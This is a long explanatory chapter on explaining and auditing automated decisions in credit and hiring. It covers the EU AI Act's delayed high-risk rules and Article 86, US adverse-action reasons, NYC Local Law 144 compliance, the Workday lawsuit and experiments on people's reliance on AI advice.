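The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because the technical standards for meeting them were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that it keeps up to date.

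The text delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it doesn't postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The wording of Article 86 is also unchanged, since the list of amendments goes straight from Article 77 to Article 95. The right has therefore existed since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, likewise says that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates.

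However, a refused applicant may find the right hard to use before December 2027. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which doesn't apply yet. A deployer could argue that until it does, there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already available.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. If a system was already in use before the high-risk rules start, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, so the provision covers every such system now on the market. Read literally, it exempts their operators from Article 86 and most of the rest of the Act, though not from its bans on certain practices. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August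 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The exemption can also be read more narrowly, so that it doesn't cover the duty to explain. The recital on this provision is about letting companies keep selling an existing design without new requirements or certification, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, an overview by a German law firm, describes the exemption as covering "the high-risk obligations". A lender can explain a refusal without redesigning anything, so this purpose gives little reason to exempt it from explaining. But a lender that refused to answer could rely on the literal text, and the courts will have to decide.

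Under the new dates, duties that were meant to work together also start at different times. Articles 13 and 26(11) are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until December 2027, even a deployer that accepts a duty to explain under Article 86 has no right under Article 13 to the information it needs to do so, and Article 26(11) doesn't yet require it to tell people that it is using a high-risk system.

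### Consumer credit and the next change to the GDPR

Under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, a refused borrower can ask a person at the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment if it involved automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision. The borrower can also state their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The article covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages, and EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026.

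Górski points out that the Consumer Credit Directive sets a much lower threshold for an explanation than the GDPR. Automated processing only has to be "involved", so the borrower doesn't need to show that a computer decided alone or that the lender drew strongly on a score. Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't apply to credit scoring, because another EU law already provides the right. That probably goes too far, since Article 86 is excluded only to the extent that the rights overlap. For example, a mortgage applicant can't use the Consumer Credit Directive, and the GDPR may not help if a loan officer really made the decision.

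The same directive limits a lender's assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The invented lender could easily defend its use of income and debt, but it would have to argue that ten points for staying at one address reflect an economic circumstance.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organizations may make them. The proposal would also allow an organization to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. These changes would have more effect on when organizations may automate decisions than on what they must explain afterward. The proposal is in a separate part of the legislative package that produced the new AI Act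 dates. In its overview *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security consultancy usd expects agreement on the remaining parts in the first half of 2027.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low.

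The official commentary on the rule describes two acceptable ways of choosing reasons from a credit score. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Shapley values also depend on this choice of reference. For the invented lender's refused applicant, both methods give debt as the reason. In other cases the methods can give different reasons, and the lender may use either.

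The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying whether the stay was too short. American applicants get reasons automatically, while Europeans have to ask but are entitled to know how the lender used the data.

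The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. The 2022 circular said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complicated to understand. The 2023 circular added that a lender can't choose the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it isn't the real one. Circulars are only guidance, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but withdrawing a circular doesn't remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the Act and Regulation B.

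The Act covers only credit. In May 2024, Colorado's governor signed an AI law that also covered areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. In its original form, the law required a deployer to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how and to what extent the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of data it used. People could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. These requirements were closer to the European model than to Regulation B. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time to revise it.

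### Which explanation of the loan would satisfy the Court

The fictional lender refused an applicant who scored 60, below the 65 needed for approval. The applicant had a high income and had lived at one address for a long time, but their debt was not low. If the lender were in the EU and its software made the decision alone, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would apply.

Sending only the formula would probably not be enough, because the applicant would have to work out how it applied to them. But the Court was thinking of complex algorithms, and this formula is short enough that it could be used in the explanation if the lender also showed the calculation.

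A list of Shapley values such as "income +17.5, debt −17.5, address +5" names all the data, but it doesn't show the applicant that approval needs 65 points or that lower debt would have been enough. If the reference were the profile with no advantages, debt would even get a value of zero.

The counterfactual "with low debt, you would have got the loan" follows the Court's suggestion, but it is also incomplete because it reveals only one of the three facts that the lender used. If the lender had recorded one of the other two incorrectly, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

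A surrogate may not explain the procedure "actually applied". Even the two-condition rule, which gives the right result for all eight profiles, isn't the procedure the lender used. A less faithful surrogate could describe a procedure that would have approved the applicant.

A short text could meet the requirement:

> We used three facts about you: your income, your debt and how long you have lived at your address. Your high income and long stay counted in your favor. You scored 60 points and needed 65. With low debt you would have scored 100 and we would have approved the loan. A shorter stay would have lowered your score to 50.

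This explanation covers the data, how they were used and the effect of changing them, without technical terms. The lender could produce it by querying its model and filling in a template. The judgment also helps reveal hidden features that explanation methods can't find. If the lender deducted 40 points from people on a data broker's list, it would have to disclose that it used their presence on the list, because that would be part of the personal data it used.

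### Scoring methods against legal duties

Sovrano and colleagues tried to turn this kind of comparison into numbers. A legal expert on the team translated Article 86 into properties that an explanation needs. It should name every feature that matters and no others, stay stable when the input changes slightly, resist manipulation to some extent, and be short. The team then rated each method from 1 to 5 on each property and divided the ratings by 5. Resistance to manipulation counts half as much as stability, because they considered it only partly required. The total is

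score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) / 3

Their ratings give these results for five of the ten methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules chosen with the help of Shapley values) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
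| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP has the highest score by a clear margin, but its lead depends on perfect ratings for faithfulness, which it deserves only for some questions. If its two faithfulness ratings were 3 instead of 5, its score would fall to 0.67 and Anchors would come first. The rankings stayed the same when Sovrano and colleagues adjusted the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary their own ratings, which are less certain than the weights. They describe the scores as indicators, not proof of compliance, and leave tests on real systems to future work.

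The scoring also omits much of what the law requires. Article 86 entitles people to learn the system's role in the decision procedure, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it and how often that happens. Querying the model can't reveal this. None of the properties covers whether a person could use the explanation to contest the decision.

State and colleagues showed several kinds of explanation for an automated credit decision to legal experts, who might have to make that judgment, and collected nine valid questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. The researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR. The experts' views on whether an explanation complied were closely connected to whether it would help people exercise their rights. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the loan example, where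 no single method's output was enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, which is to present each output with a card that also communicates the explanation's limitations.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks even better technical explanations would fail to justify a decision, because how a decision-maker reaches a result is different from the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe their neurons firing or their mood. In his view, a refused borrower needs the same kind of justification from a bank. Feature weights written for engineers instead create what he calls a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the borrower learns nothing useful.

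Górski compares banks that buy scores to a court that relies on an expert witness. The judge may nearly always follow the expert, but can't give "the expert said so" as the only reason. Similarly, a bank should explain which data it considered, why they are relevant, how the score fits into its procedure and which legal and contractual rules apply. Górski accepts that the exact workings of the scoring model would remain a black box.

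A technical explanation can't show whether a decision was acceptable. "Your debt was not low" may be accurate, but it doesn't show why the lender considers that level of debt too high, or whether the lender is allowed to give points for an address.

But a justification can hide what the model did. Suppose an applicant has a high income, low debt and a long stay, and the lender refuses them because they are on the broker's list. A loan officer who sees only the final score of 60 might write to the applicant that their finances don't support a loan of this size. The letter could cite the right rules and sound convincing, even though the applicant's income and debt are already as good as the formula allows. The applicant might then spend months improving finances that had nothing to do with the refusal.

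We accept a judge's written reasons partly because we can't rerun the judge with one fact changed. We can rerun a model that way, so the comparison with judges is weaker here than it looks. If the officer claims that debt caused the refusal, an examiner can lower the debt, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. If the refusal had several sufficient causes, the examiner would have to change more than one fact.

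An American case shows what can happen without such a test. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing his COMPAS score, and he objected that he couldn't examine the secret formula. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, and Górski notes that the secrecy was acceptable partly because there were separate reasons for the sentence. Those reasons may well have justified it, but they couldn't show whether Loomis would have received the same sentence with a lower score.

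European law already points toward requiring explanations to describe the procedure "actually applied" and to be intelligible. A purely invented justification would fail the first requirement, and a list of weights would fail the second. A lender could meet both by first querying the model to find which facts changed the result, and then defending its use of those facts. If it can't defend using one of them, it should change the model instead of the explanation it gives the applicant.

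## What an outside examiner needs to audit a system

An applicant who receives an explanation usually has to trust that the lender has described its own model correctly, but an audit lets somebody else check. An audit needs a claim about the system, a standard for judging that claim, evidence, an examiner who is independent of the owner, and a consequence if the claim fails.

Suppose a lender says that its model treats men and women equally. An examiner can't audit this claim until the lender specifies whether it means approval rates, error rates or the formula itself. The claim that women's approval rate is at least 80 percent of men's is specific enough to check against the past year's applications. If the figure turns out to be 60 percent and the lender can ignore it, the examiner has measured the disparity without anyone being held accountable for it.

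*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) defines a criterion audit as an audit against criteria fixed in advance. Its criteria for audits under New York City's law on hiring software include governance and risk assessment, which it describes as prerequisites for rigorous statistics. Approval rates, for example, mean little if nobody can say which version of a model produced them.

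### What each kind of access can establish

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by the examiner's level of access. With black-box access, the examiner can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access also includes some of the model's internals, and white-box access includes all of them and lets the examiner retrain the model. The 2018 survey had already separated methods that query a model from methods that use its internals. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

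Take the version of the invented lender that secretly deducts 40 points from anyone on a data broker's list.

| Evidence | What the examiner could learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Which features the lender says it uses | Whether that is true |
| Records of past decisions | How often each group got a loan, and that people with identical forms got different answers | Why they did |
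| Queries | That low debt can turn a refusal into an approval, and that the address never does | The broker's list, and how many people in each group have low debt |
| The model's internals | The ten points for the address and the 40-point deduction | Who is on the list, and which groups the deduction affects most |
| Training data and notes | Whether the recorded outcomes were repayments or earlier loan officers' refusals | What the finished model does |

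White-box access doesn't include the training data, so an examiner with every weight in a model may still be unable to trace a fault to its source. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed a chest scan from their heart attack data, they had to know that the scan could be a consequence of the heart attack, which they couldn't have learned by inspecting the model.

Casper and colleagues object to relying on queries mainly because queries can prove that a fault exists but, without further assumptions, can't prove that none does. If a fault affects one in every 10,000 possible applications, an examiner who submits 10,000 at random has a 37 percent chance of missing it. Queries also reflect the examiner's ideas about what to test. An owner can make a biased model look unbiased, so the examiner should choose the test cases and confirm that the model under test is the one making the decisions.

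An auditor with access to a model's internals can test whether the model holds particular information about a person. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries alone can only provide examples, but with the internals the auditor could train a classifier to predict from the chatbot's internal signals whether a user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the chatbot would have no information on which to base the pandering. The same test could show whether a hiring model encodes an applicant's sex after processing a résumé. However, a classifier may fail only because it is weak, and even a successful one shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

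How much an examiner gains from seeing a model's internals depends on the system. Casper and colleagues draw most of their evidence from image and language models, where examiners search for rare inputs that cause bad behavior, and knowing the weights makes that search far more efficient. Liu and Yang later audited clinical models and found nearly all of the large planted flaws from predictions alone, and access to the weights barely improved their surrogate models. Bilodeau and colleagues' tests of gradients on images showed that access to internals doesn't guarantee good explanations.

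*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, but an examiner also needs records of real decisions to support claims about groups.

### How much data an examiner needs

An examiner can prove discriminatory treatment with a single pair of queries. If the model gives the same applicant different scores when only the recorded sex changes, it is using sex. To show a discriminatory effect, the examiner needs data on many real decisions, because outcomes for any two groups will differ a little by chance.

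Statisticians plan such a test by fixing two risks. At the 5 percent level, a test raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the groups' true rates are equal. With 80 percent power, it detects a real difference of the stated size 80 percent of the time. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

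| Selection rates | Ratio of the rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | About 385 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | About 6,700 |

The ratio is the same in both rows, but an audit would require about 17 times as many people in the second. The difference between the rates is ten times smaller there, which alone would multiply the number by 100, but rates near zero also vary less by chance, which offsets part of the increase. A lender that approves half its applicants could supply enough records within weeks, while an employer that hires one applicant in 20 might never have enough.

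Unequal treatment is harder to detect when a minority group is small. Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and 200 of them belong to one ethnic group. If an employer's software selects 50 percent of the other applicants and 40 percent of this group, a significance test will detect the difference about 80 percent of the time. If the rates are 5 and 4 percent, the test will detect the difference only about 11 percent of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would provide almost no evidence about whether the software is fair.

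Small samples can also produce false accusations of bias. If the software selects 5 percent of people regardless of group, there is about a one in four chance that it will select three or fewer from a group of 100. That group's selection rate would then be at most 60 percent of the overall rate.

An examiner who can only query the model could invent 6,700 applicants per group. The test would then measure the software's effect on invented people, and the result would depend on the incomes and debts the examiner chose for them.

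### Logs, documentation and conformity assessment in the AI Act

Article 11 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to document some of this evidence. The provider must draw up technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the system's design, the origin of its training data, the provider's tests and the system's known limitations.

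Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically in logs throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For other systems, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working, which leaves the provider a lot of choice about what to record.

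If the invented lender logged only dates and scores, an examiner could count refusals but couldn't rerun any of them. Suppose the lender lowered its threshold from 65 to 60 in June. An applicant with 60 points would be refused in May, but one with the same score would get a loan in July. Without a record of the model's version, the difference would look arbitrary. Six months is also a short period for measuring errors. ProPublica followed defendants for two years to see who reoffended, and a loan can go bad later than that.

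A conformity assessment under Article 43 checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body must sometimes be involved for biometric systems, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow the assessment rules for those products. A provider's assessment of its own credit-scoring system, however careful, isn't an audit in the sense used here because it has no independent examiner.

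Public authorities can check a system later by demanding its documentation and training data. They can also ask for source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and if testing and the other evidence have proved insufficient. A refused applicant or a journalist has no such right.

European standards bodies are writing harmonized standards, technical specifications that are supposed to show providers how to comply with the Act. A system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, according to the European Parliament. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the only one published so far for high-risk systems covers quality management, which is how a provider organizes its work. A provider with excellent procedures can still build a model with very unequal error rates, so an examiner will need the standards that are still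 in development or will have to defend a standard of their own. Even the postponed deadline of December 2027 leaves little time to finish the remaining standards.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has a stricter independence requirement. It covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, a summary of the results is public, and candidates have received notice. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

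Auditors have to report an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) explains that they must calculate it both for standalone groups, such as women, and for intersectional ones, such as Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply.

| | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both |
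|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60 selected | 40 selected | 100 of 200 |
| Men | 40 selected | 60 selected | 100 of 200 |
| Both | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | |

Women and men have the same selection rate, as do the two ethnic groups, so every standalone ratio is 1. But women in group B and men in group A each have a ratio of 40/60 = 0.67. American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate further.

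Some software scores people without selecting any of them. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and these are 18 men and 2 women, women are a ninth as likely as men to get an interview.

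New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring software for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. Auditors don't have to test whether the software picks people who can do the job. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to fix disparities. An employer can therefore comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5, which means that the software selects one group at half the rate of the most-selected group, though other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the rules don't specify whether to audit the software alone or the whole hiring process. If recruiters reject most of the women whom the software recommends, an audit of the software alone won't detect it.

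The biggest gap in New York City's AI hiring law is its scope. The law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet this test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether its use meets the test.

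### What studies of compliance found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

These 95 percent of employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that theirs was out of scope, or may have sent notices by email. The study calls this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had anything to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. The survey also turned up two audit reports that the students had missed. The 18 reports may still overstate how common publication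 was, because the researchers' starting list included employers already known to have published audits.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories and taken it down before the study began. The study can't prove that employers suppress bad results, but employers do have a motive. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a lawsuit for much more.

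Auditors had also left out 20 percent of the ratios because the group made up less than 2 percent of the data. The rules allow this, and the calculation above shows why such ratios are unreliable, but the audit then gives no protection to the smallest groups, often Indigenous people. The rules let employers increase the sample size by pooling their data with those of other users of the same software, but a pooled ratio may not describe any single employer if each sets up the software differently.

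In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of Local Law 144's first two years. DLA Piper reports that the city's enforcement agency examined the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75 percent never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

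The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so even the comptroller's figure does not cover employers that published none. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations beyond those that people complain about. Relying on complaints is a serious weakness, because job applicants rarely know that software has scored them.

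The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which also lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can compel a company to disclose records that an audit law does not. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, whose software employers use to receive and sort applications, claiming that it discriminated by race, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Claims under California law survived because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

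The parties are currently disputing whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case, which the court provisionally allowed in May 2025 to proceed as a group action. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

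Workday's filings include facts that a New York audit report can leave out. Workday names three features that match or rank applicants, and says that two different companies built them and trained them on different data. Each employer decides which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday uses these facts to argue that the applicants' experiences differ too much for one case, and that it made none of the hiring decisions. If it is right about the differences, they are also a reason to audit each feature and configuration separately.

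To join the age-discrimination case against Workday, people must show that its software "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday argues there is no evidence it did. Applicants can hardly prove this themselves, because Workday and the employers hold the records. A log of each use and a notice to the applicant would settle the question quickly. A court can order a company to hand over such records, but only if they exist. After more than three years, the court in this case is still deciding who may take part.

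### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Owners' main objection to audits is that examiners could leak or copy their models, which is a real risk. Even the lowest level of access is enough to copy a very small model, as eight queries recover the invented lender's whole table. For large models, Casper and colleagues say that sharing a few weights is unlikely to do much harm, but that some intermediate calculations could let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

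Several arrangements could reduce the risk of giving an outside examiner access to confidential data and models. The examiner could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, which the owner would then run on the real system. In Amsterdam, the city similarly ran Lighthouse Reports' calculations on its own records. The journalists never had to hold welfare recipients' files, but they had to rely on the city to run the tests correctly. Examiners could also work at the owner's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites, or sign confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign.

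These safeguards make a blanket refusal of access hard to justify, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment already rules out refusing outright to explain individual decisions. The public still can't check an examiner's work done under secure access, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers need those details because a finding of no bias from 500 queries is much weaker evidence than one from a year of decisions.

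Privacy is hard to reconcile with auditing because an examiner can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes using protected attributes only in the audit and never passing them to the software that scores applicants. This protects against misuse, but somebody still has to collect the data, and applicants may not want to give it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and data reliability among the main difficulties of audits under the New York law.

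Missing answers can hide a disparity between groups. Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. If 200 of the rejected women had left the question about sex blank, the records would show 400 of 800 women selected, and the ratio would be 1. An auditor should therefore report how many people are missing from each calculation and how much they could change the result.

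An examiner has reason to start with the evidence that takes the least effort to obtain and could still settle the claim. For group selection rates, that means decision records with protected attributes, which can be analyzed without access to the model's weights. If the claim is that a certain feature has no effect, querying the system is an easy way to test it. The AI Act follows the same order for source code, requiring authorities to try other evidence first. The drawback is that someone has to notice when the easier evidence isn't enough. An examiner who finds that identical forms received opposite decisions has good reason to ask for the model's internals, but one who has only the lender's published documents would not find out about those decisions.

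## Whether explanations help the people who decide

An auditor might examine the hypothetical lender's software once a year, but a loan officer sees its advice on every application. Organizations often give such employees explanations to help them catch the software's mistakes. Studying the explanations alone can't show whether this works, so researchers run experiments that compare the decisions people make with and without them.

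### Four goals that need different tests

An explanation might help someone understand a model, trust it to the right degree, make better decisions, or accept the outcome. Understanding a model does not guarantee better decisions. A loan officer could know the 65-point formula by heart and still have no idea which applicants will repay.

To test understanding, experimenters ask people to predict the model's output for a new case. They measure trust with questionnaires, but people don't always act on the trust they report, so some experiments also measure how far advice moves them:

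weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees the model's figure of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, their weight of advice is 0.5.

Experimenters test whether explanations help people decide better by comparing their final decisions with the correct answers. If one group gets advice with explanations and the other gets no help, any improvement could come from the advice. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same advice without them.

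Studies usually measure acceptance by users' ratings. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians rated an AI system as more useful when it explained its recommendations. This suggests that they would be more willing to use it, but not that they would treat patients better.

Trusting a model to the right degree means following its good advice and rejecting its bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes two ways to fail, over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose software advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right on 80 of them. An officer who follows all the advice over-relies on the software in the 20 cases where it is wrong, while one who rejects some of the 80 correct recommendations under-relies on it in those cases.

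| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrules the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 cases) | 72 correct decisions | 8 mistakes (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20 cases) | 12 mistakes (over-reliance) | 8 correct decisions |

The officer makes 80 correct decisions, as many as the software would have made alone. Suppose explanations make all the advice more convincing, and the officer follows four more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. The officer now agrees with the software on 92 applications instead of 84, and would probably report more trust in it, but still makes 80 correct decisions. The share of wrong advice that the officer accepts rises from 60 to 80 percent.

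### Readable models and large mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people, recruited online, estimated apartment prices with help from a simple weighted formula that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the formula's predictions, but only some people saw its weights. For nearly all the apartments, the predictions were the same for everyone.

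People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than people given the hidden eight-feature version, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely, even though on typical apartments people would have done better on average by accepting the formula's prediction.

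The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same happened in the second experiment, which used lower prices, and in the fourth. The published test statistics imply small to moderate differences of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

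The third experiment found no such difference. Participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look harder at each apartment. In the fourth experiment, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the strange apartment. They also suspected that people in the first two experiments had anchored on their own guesses of the model's output. But nobody made such guesses in the fourth experiment, and without the warning the difference still appeared, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

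The participants were laypeople using one kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. The results also don't refute the case for readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom test because they had seen in the formula how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Studying a model before an organization adopts it can reveal a fault like this, as it did when doctors found the asthma rule, even if people who only glance at the weights while making a decision may miss it.

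### Whether people and AI together beat either alone

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations came with an AI system's advice. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people using it. In an experiment on predicting loan defaults, for example, people with the model's help scored 0.68 on a scale where unaided people scored 0 and the model alone scored 1.

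One possible reason was that people had little to add because the AI had been so much more accurate than they were. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate. Online workers, about 100 in each condition, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time, the AI alone 84 percent, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score 89 percent.

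When the AI also highlighted the words that LIME identified as most influential, accuracy was 88 percent, not significantly different from accuracy with the confidence score alone. No type of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

Explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and the admission questions, they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, as in the loan officer example. Even so, among participants judging beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw explanations written by a person, with a counterargument whenever the AI was unsure, found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only the confidence score.

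### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people accept wrong advice because they think checking it isn't worth the effort. If so, an explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people in total.

Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions, the explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

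The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on large mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, but didn't measurably reduce it on small or medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, because they took so much work to follow. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the average rate of over-reliance was zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze.

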